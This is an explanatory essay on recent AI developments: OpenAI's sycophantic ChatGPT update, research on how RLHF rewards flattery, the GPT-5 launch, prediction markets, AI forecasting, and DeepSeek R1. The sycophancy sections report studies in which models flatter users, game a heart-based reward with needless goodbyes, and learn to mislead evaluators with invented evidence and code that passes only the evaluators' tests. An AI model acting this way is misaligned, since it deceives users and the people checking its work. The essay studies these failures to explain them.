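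*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers had made many versions and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. One version, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The A/B tests were therefore a selection by popularity among versions that had all scored well.

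The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep people talking and praised them extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the concern never reached the formal review, though OpenAI still had more warning than its own account suggests.

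After the release, one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI restored an earlier version, called GG, which was less sycophantic but still had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

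### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Companies can't ask a person to judge every reply during training, so they use a reward model, a second model that learns from people's past reactions to predict how much they would approve of a new reply. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she plans to deduct her whole rent from her taxes because she works at home on Fridays. Reply A tells her that she can't and explains the rule. Reply B praises her for planning ahead, calls the idea sensible and mentions at the very end that limits may apply. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the total reward depends on how much weight approval gets:

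| Reply | Accuracy | Predicted approval | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corrects her | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| B flatters her | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Once users' approval counts for more than half of the reward, the less accurate reply scores higher. Adding a new signal or raising its weight is enough to reward flattery, even if nobody decides to do so.

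Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does next. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on people's judgments.) Many reward models use the same Bradley–Terry model as Arena. If people choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the simplest case, where replies differ only in whether they agree with the user's mistake,

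new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where β is how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Say the model agreed with such mistakes 20% of the time before training:

| β | Share of replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

With enough training, the model agrees nearly every time, even though only six in ten people preferred agreement. If 60% had instead preferred the correction, training at β = 5 would have cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

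Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. For each question, they compared 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger sets made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. They didn't test OpenAI's reward signals, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how large the effect was in ChatGPT.

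Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the reply. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible, and users who press a thumbs-up button are judging replies to their own prompts. The woman with the rent deduction believes she is right, so reply A looks wrong to her. A paid grader who looked up the rule would have no stake in her being right.

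### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta tried something similar in its own chatbot and published the figures in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a reply a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

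| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tended to leave a heart when a conversation ended pleasantly, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes several times in a row. Its replies were also more cheerful, but not longer.

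The 28% increase is small in absolute terms. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart to begin with, so the gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and the people who leave hearts may be unusual. The helpfulness score isn't a direct measure of usefulness, because it comes from another reward model, trained on the judgments of hired annotators. But the experiment isolates the cause, which OpenAI's account can't do, because Han and colleagues changed only one weight while OpenAI changed several things at once.

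### More convincing, no more correct

Wrong answers that look right are harder to notice than a goodbye in the wrong place. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce such answers too. The study used small models from 2023, so its exact rates have little bearing on current models.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether a reply came from the model before or after the training.

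For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from Arena votes and another on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments, so they imitated what testers usually do and rewarded any program that passed two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
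|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more often correct than before. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models', so they hadn't become lazy. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and tended to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's more obviously broken program passed 58% of the benchmark's.

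Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, and people with an hour and a search engine would presumably have caught more errors. But three minutes is probably longer than most people spend before they click a thumbs-up. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the damage came from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

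### How people rate a model that agrees with them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the agreeable model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

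Participants also rated their trust in the model's competence, which is close to asking how capable it is. The agreeable model scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the critical one, although the two differed only in whether they had been told to take the user's side. Many people called the agreeable model "objective" or "fair". Some of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism, because the other model disapproved of what people had done and there was no neutral version for comparison. The researchers left one out because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

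In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions.

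| Version | Correct answers after a user kept arguing for a wrong one | Correct answers on a knowledge test without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 53% |
| No special instructions | 60% | 54% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 54% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 54% |

People gave the accuracy-first version 3.7 out of 5 for trust and the ordinary one 4.3. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model. The accuracy figures come from separate tests, however, so nobody in the study chose a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions may also have made the accuracy-first version sound colder, and the effect of its tone on the ratings can't be separated from the effect of its disagreement. Nor was it clearly more useful, since the final drafts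 were about equally good when another 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails.

Many people still prefer a sycophantic model when they can compare it with others. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them therefore seem to have known that they were choosing it because they felt understood, rather than because its advice was better.

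In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read replies that ranged from critical to absurdly flattering. They generally found moderate support the warmest and heavier flattery less warm. This may help explain why HH won its A/B test and was then ridiculed. One warm reply is pleasant, but the praise seems insincere when every idea gets it, including soggy cereal. Alternatively, the typical user may have kept liking HH while a vocal minority didn't. OpenAI's accounts don't include figures that would show which explanation is right.

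### Missing GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Its release drew several complaints, including from users who found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend.

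OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million people, enough to fill any forum with requests for the old model. The attachment could also be dangerous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but they are a reason not to treat users' devotion to a model as proof that it is good for them.

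OpenAI partly gave in to the people who missed GPT-4o. In October Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and users could choose among personalities. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 followed in November with a chattier tone, which a Vice columnist cautiously judged casual without being sycophantic.

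### Tests for sycophancy, and the case for listening to users

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' reactions look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. Testing for sycophancy wasn't new, as Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The promises are sensible, but a test helps only if the company is willing to hold back a model that fails it, even if users like that model.

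The problem also outlasted the update. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini, which is newer than GPT-5, sided with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time when given no special instructions. A neutral model would do so about half the time. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model outside ChatGPT, so the figure may not describe what most users get. The problem is also not limited to OpenAI's models. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Most of those models are now old.

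OpenAI's first statement also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but its value depends on how satisfaction is measured. One obvious measure is whether people come back, and HH did well on that too. Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage and keep agreement at 20%. However, a person or program must first recognise that the belief is false.

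Companies still have reason to listen to their users. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and benchmarks miss many of these faults, such as a model continuing to use bullet points after someone has asked it to stop. Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not want what users want. Their milder version received nearly 10% more hearts while its helpfulness score fell 4%, and they saw none of the repeated goodbyes.

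Users also found the fault in HH in one weekend, after OpenAI's fixed tests had missed it. But they found it by posting examples and explaining what was wrong with them, whereas a thumbs-up on a flattering reply comes with no explanation.

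## The GPT-5 launch: disappointed users, measured progress and forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, but many others thought the new model wasn't very good, and within days commentators were asking whether AI progress had stalled. In tests, GPT-5 roughly matched or slightly beat its best rivals and far outperformed GPT-4, released in March 2023. Whether people saw the launch as a success or a failure depended largely on what they compared GPT-5 with.

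### What OpenAI had promised

Many people had expected GPT-5 a year earlier, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), and OpenAI raised expectations during the wait. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). At the launch he promised "PhD-level intelligence" and called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", the business news site Quartz reported.

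The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that people had learned to expect a much bigger model with each new GPT number. GPT-5 wasn't significantly bigger, and the article argues that OpenAI would previously have called such a refinement something like GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 fell short of these promises. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reviewed the benchmarks at the time and found, in *GPT-5*, that the model scored about the same as Gemini and Grok on PhD-level science questions and failed to beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. It improved on advanced maths in line with the existing trend. It came first on a test of research skills, but by less than the margin of error. These are good results for a new product, but they don't show that OpenAI had built a different kind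 of model from its competitors.

OpenAI also showed charts with errors during its launch broadcast. VentureBeat reported that Altman blamed tired staff and said the figures in the accompanying documents were correct.

### A broken switch and a map of "Onegon"

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu. OpenAI replaced the menu with a router, a program that selects which version of GPT-5 answers each prompt. The router sends easy questions to a quick version and hard ones to a version that works through the problem before answering.

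On launch day the router's automatic switch failed for several hours. Altman admitted the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who tested GPT-5 on a hard problem during the failure may therefore have got an answer from the quick version, which would have been a fair test of ChatGPT that day but a poor one of GPT-5. They would have had trouble finding this out, since Altman also promised in his statement to make it clearer which model was answering.

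The failure doesn't show that routers are a bad idea. Goldman (2025) suggested in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that they might be the future of AI. But OpenAI soon brought back the menu, along with GPT-4o for paying users. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman later said the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch.

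Meanwhile, screenshots of mistakes were spreading. Quartz described maps that labelled Oregon "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin", a timeline with an invented president called "Willian H. Brusen", and a wrong solution to 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79). The maps were probably the least informative, because drawing legible words in a picture is a different skill from knowing the names of the states. A user who asked for a plain list would presumably have got "Oregon". The algebra mistake is harder to excuse in a model described as having "PhD-level intelligence", although the screenshot doesn't show which version of GPT-5 answered.

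Other people were impressed. Quartz also reported that use of OpenAI's models through its API, the service that lets programmers build them into their own software, doubled within 24 hours. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, saw major improvements in extracting data from complex legal documents, and Willison called GPT-5 his new favourite model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) noted that GPT-5 seemed best at turning an idea into a website or an app, which didn't produce viral examples. A misspelt map is funny at a glance, so it spreads more easily than a list of dates correctly extracted from a contract, which interests only the people who need it.

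Most of the people who complained about losing GPT-4o knew which model they were using. Arena voters, who compare replies without knowing which models wrote them, ranked GPT-5 first on the text leaderboard when it debuted, ahead of GPT-4o. But they presumably compared GPT-5 without ChatGPT's router, and they were choosing between replies to prompts they had just typed, not giving up a chatbot they had talked to every day for a year. Their votes therefore don't show that the complaints were unreasonable.

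### What people had been using before

GPT-5's slower version is a reasoning model, a type that OpenAI had offered since September 2024. Hardly anyone used them. Altman gave the daily figures in a post that Willison (2025) recorded:

| ChatGPT users | Used a reasoning model on a given day, before GPT-5 | After GPT-5's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

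These are shares of users per day, so more people had probably tried a reasoning model at some point. But for most people "ChatGPT" had meant GPT-4o. According to Fast Company (2025), the figures explain why OpenAI expected a much warmer reception than it got, because the company was judging its models by abilities that most of its customers had never used.

On a given day after the launch, 93% of free users still got answers without reasoning. They were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5's quick version, an improved model that also didn't reason, and they mainly noticed its different personality. On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for those that don't reason. Someone who used only models without reasoning saw less than half of the improvement.

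GPT-5 was a big improvement for some free users because the router gave them their first reasoning model. In a subtitle, Wildeford calls GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". Altman's figures suggest that about one free user in sixteen got this improvement on a given day.

Enthusiasts, at the other end, had been using o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They already had most of the improvement, so they gained only a little from GPT-5.

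### How far GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4

METR put GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On the forum LessWrong, the user tdko compared this with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. GPT-5's 95% interval ran from 1 hour to 4.5 hours, so its lead over either model could have been partly due to chance.

Epoch AI found that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. These ratios imply horizons of about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and five and a half minutes for GPT-4. Both gains fit METR's long-term trend.

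Epoch AI found dramatic gains on ordinary benchmarks too, but these are less convincing because it chose benchmarks that were widely cited in each period and that the older model had struggled with. A new model will show a large gain on a test that the old model fails and everyone is working on. Still, this was a sensible way to capture what people were excited about, and Epoch AI had little choice, because GPT-3's benchmarks left little room for improvement by 2025 (OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99% on one of them). However, Epoch AI sometimes had to compare GPT-5 with later, improved versions of GPT-4, which made the gain look smaller.

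The horizons also need a correction. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can pass through that range without improving much. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 included most of that range. If we count only the part of each gain outside it, GPT-4's horizon grew about 13-fold from GPT-3's (from 9 seconds to 2 minutes), and GPT-5's grew about 4.6-fold from GPT-4's (from 30 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes). This calculation is rough, since difficulty isn't completely flat in that range, but it suggests that people who felt GPT-5 was a smaller leap than GPT-4 were right, even though the uncorrected gains of 25-fold and 36-fold look similar.

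### Why a large gain can feel small

*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* lists five main OpenAI releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5: GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. If a 25-fold gain in horizon had been spread evenly over the six steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each model's horizon would have been only about 1.7 times as long as the previous model's (25^(1/6) ≈ 1.7). GPT-5's actual horizon was 1.5 times as long as o3's.

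A step of that size is almost impossible to notice on everyday tasks. The table uses METR's curve and assumes a steepness β of 0.8 for all three models.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | GPT-4's chance of success | o3's chance | GPT-5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 38% | 86% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 45% | 53% |

Someone who switched from o3 to GPT-5 and gave it ten-minute tasks would notice one fewer failure in about 30 attempts. If she had gone straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, she would have seen failures drop from more than half of her attempts to one in nine. The technology would have advanced just as far whether or not she had used o3 in between.

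Competition also hides progress. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. People who tried GPT-4 during its year in the lead were used to something much worse, but by the time GPT-5 launched, rival models were already nearly as good.

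OpenAI had released models gradually on purpose. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that people and institutions "need time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". The newsletter Transformer, which quotes this testimony, agrees that the approach mostly worked but raises the concern that GPT-5 undid some of it. Small steps give people time to adjust, but they also make it easy to conclude at each one that little has changed.

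### Betting on the "best" model

Quartz's account of the launch contrasts the good reviews with "the market's harsh verdict". On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, the price of a bet on OpenAI having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in one hour that Thursday night. It looks as though bettors had tried GPT-5 and found it poor.

The rules make that unlikely. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, a page on a trading site, reproduces them. The contract would pay out on the company whose model had the highest score on Arena's text board, with style control off, at noon in New York on 31 August. If two companies tied, the one that came first in the alphabet would win, so Google would beat OpenAI. Traders bet $7.5 million on these terms.

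So traders were forecasting which company's replies visitors to one website would like best, with no adjustment for length or formatting. A one-point lead on Arena's scale would settle the contract, although a model with that lead should win only 50.1% of votes. A trader who was certain that GPT-5 was the most capable model in the world but expected voters to prefer Gemini should have bet on Google.

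The rules may also explain why the price collapsed. GPT-5 had just reached first place on the text board, which adjusts for style by default, but the contract used the unadjusted scores. Traders most likely looked up those scores and saw GPT-5 behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the fall fits this explanation. A share pays $1 if the company wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 75 cents means odds of 3 to 1 in OpenAI's favour, and 14 cents means odds of about 6 to 1 against. To justify that change, traders would need evidence about 18 times as likely if OpenAI was going to lose as if it was going to win. An early look at the list that settles the bet could be evidence that strong, while a few bad screenshots would be far too weak.

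Google won, and the OpenAI shares became worthless. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists some of the traders who did best. One bet against OpenAI at an average price of 26.8 cents, which matches the market before the fall, and made about $100,000. If he held his shares to the end, he staked about $37,000. Another bet on OpenAI at an average of 18.3 cents and made $52,000, which is possible only if he sold at a higher price before the end. Traders can profit by guessing how other traders will react, without being right about the outcome or the models.

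METR's measurements show how much the contract differed from a measure of capability, at least in software. METR had tested the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tdko reported that the model's horizon was only 39 minutes. GPT-5's was three and a half times as long. In reply, another user wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had recently become his favourite model. He could prefer it despite its shorter horizon, and the people who bet on Google only needed that kind of preference to be common.

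The confusion has continued. PredictMarketCap, a site that tracks such bets, explained in 2026 that the "best AI model" contracts on both Polymarket and its rival Kalshi settle on Arena's leaderboard. In the same article, it wrote that OpenAI had "just a 14% chance of having the best model by year-end". Under that rule, Google would have won in late November 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard, even though Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index.

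Prices may sometimes contain information that the public doesn't have. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew describes a handful of accounts that bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. That contract was about a release date, but AI companies also test unreleased models on Arena and get the scores in private, so some of their staff could have a good idea who will win the next "best model" contract. If they bet on it, the price would be a better forecast of Arena's votes but not a better measure of capability.

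### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote a post on X giving a political interpretation of the state of AI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full.

Sacks wrote that "doomers", people who fear that AI will become catastrophically powerful, had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a superintelligence. He wrote that the best models were instead clustering around similar benchmark scores, and that companies kept overtaking each other, which shouldn't happen if one of them had taken off. He also saw each company's models developing their own specialities. With five large American companies competing, he argued, no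 one company or government would control the technology. He added that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI, because models still needed a lot of prompting and people had to check their work.

Transformer treated this as the launch's most serious consequence. It argued that most people had confused a disappointing product with a slowdown in AI progress, that policymakers would adopt the same view, and that people like Sacks might gain a false sense of security.

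Sacks's post is weak evidence for that worry. He based his argument on benchmark scores and the number of competitors, not on broken routers or misspelt maps, and he praised the "strong improvement" across the leading companies. He also wrote that the situation could change. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted the post, agreed with Sacks that a take-off wasn't happening, even though he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5.

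The clustering Sacks cited was evidence against one company having pulled far ahead, but it was no reason to expect slow progress, because companies can stay close together while all improving quickly. In 2025, a different company took the lead on Epoch AI's index every couple of months, while the best score rose faster than it had before reasoning models.

Sacks's description of competition has held up well. In November 2026, three different companies had the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index. His remarks about prompting have held up less well, at least in mathematics, where most of the results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came from a single prompt each. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Sacks thought the evidence had ruled out a move in this direction, though it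 falls short of the take-off he was arguing against, since Anthropic's rivals are still close behind.

### Had progress stalled?

The stronger claim in August 2025 was that AI was reaching its limits. Quartz asked whether building ever larger models had stopped working. It quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, who wrote that nobody with intellectual integrity could still believe that "pure scaling will get us to AGI".

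Transformer replied persuasively that GPT-5 wasn't a test of scaling, because it wasn't much bigger than earlier models. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blamed the coverage on expectations. Neither argument proved that progress would continue, but METR's public chart showed GPT-5 right on the trend.

After that the trend got steeper. In January 2026, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of test tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. By May even these were too easy, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is about 12 times GPT-5's horizon, 15 months after GPT-5's launch. The multiple is approximate because the tasks have changed, but if progress had stalled, the best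 models would still have horizons of two or three hours.

Later progress is weaker evidence against Marcus's claim than against the headlines, because his claim was only about pure scaling. Much of that progress came from training models to reason and to work as agents, so it doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

The same report also includes evidence that supports sceptics. The 27 hours applies to tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on the open-ended ones. A person who uses AI mainly for advice or criticism could fairly say that it has improved much less than the chart suggests.

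It is harder to say whether the launch changed what the public expects of AI, because the experiments on guessing a model's abilities asked people to predict its next answer or its next score, not what AI will be able to do in 2030. To test whether impressions of current models affect forecasts, researchers could give one group GPT-5's quick version for a week and another group its reasoning version, without telling either which it had. They could then ask both groups when they expect AI to do a certain job as well as a person. If the group with the quick version gave later dates, impressions would be affecting forecasts, and the size of the difference would show how much it matters that so few people had used a reasoning model.

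### What forecasters did instead

Professional forecasters work mostly from measurements, and their views moved in both directions after the launch. Some LessWrong users took GPT-5's horizon as evidence against the fastest predictions, such as those in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. They were right about the near term. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against its first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this estimate to about 75%.

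Forecasts then began to shorten. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons were new measurements from METR, but one was Kokotajlo's impression of a new model. He had thought that an automated coder would need a horizon of three years at 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

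Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience, which shows that one surprising result can be a weak reason to abandon a forecast, even for an expert. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Within two months METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the longest measured horizon was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although it came from harder tasks, on which the same number means a more capable model.

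In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

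Their main evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI, so Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Their previous model had put the chance of this happening so soon at under 4%. The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution at 1.2 to 2.4 times by the same calculation.

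Naam compared the forecasts with data from inside the companies and thinks the forecasts are far too aggressive. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as those Google saw in its own work, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario were over 110 times as long as those at either Google or OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, models may keep improving on tests while companies' research speeds up less than Lifland and colleagues expect.

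One method in the November update relies on what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity. It takes the reported "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their work, and extrapolates how fast the part above 1 is doubling. This puts the superhuman researcher in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic, and METR's first trial with programmers is a good reason to take the warning seriously. If staff have always reported twice the true gain, the doubling time is unaffected and the forecast is only one doubling too early. But if they exaggerate more with each impressive new model, some of the reported growth isn't real, and the date could be wrong by much more.

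## DeepSeek R1: a popular app, a market fall and pressure on policy

In January 2025, a free chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced many people that the United States was losing its lead in AI. The company released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January. A week later, its app had replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to Nana Bianca's *China’s DeepSeek AI is hitting Nvidia where it hurts*.

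First place on a download chart mostly shows that people are curious. According to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, published by Economy Middle East, the app was only 14th on Google Play, up from 133rd on 24 January, and the United States accounted for 15% of its downloads. These figures don't measure how many people kept using the app or thought its answers were better.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, the biggest maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, or about $593 billion. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise* reports that this was the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. The shares rose 8.9% the next day (PhoneArena's *Unlike Nvidia, Apple benefits from the emergence of Chinese AI app DeepSeek*), recovering a little over two-fifths of the loss. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

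Many people concluded that R1 was as good as the best American models, that it had cost almost nothing to build, and that the United States no longer led. The evidence at the time supported a weaker version of each claim.

### Was R1 as good as OpenAI's best model?

MacStories' *DeepSeek Tops the App Store Charts* reported that R1 "matches or outperforms OpenAI's o1 model in some tests", but it did not do so in all of them. In DeepSeek's own results, R1 scored 79.8% on a hard maths competition and o1 scored 79.2%. The competition had 30 problems, so the lead was less than a fifth of one problem. On PhD-level science questions, R1 trailed o1 by 71.5% to 75.7%.

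*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first matching an open-weight model's score on a broad index and the open model's weights becoming public. By this measure R1, released on 20 January, was 130 days behind. That goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. R1 had therefore caught up with o1-preview, but not with the full o1, which came out in December.

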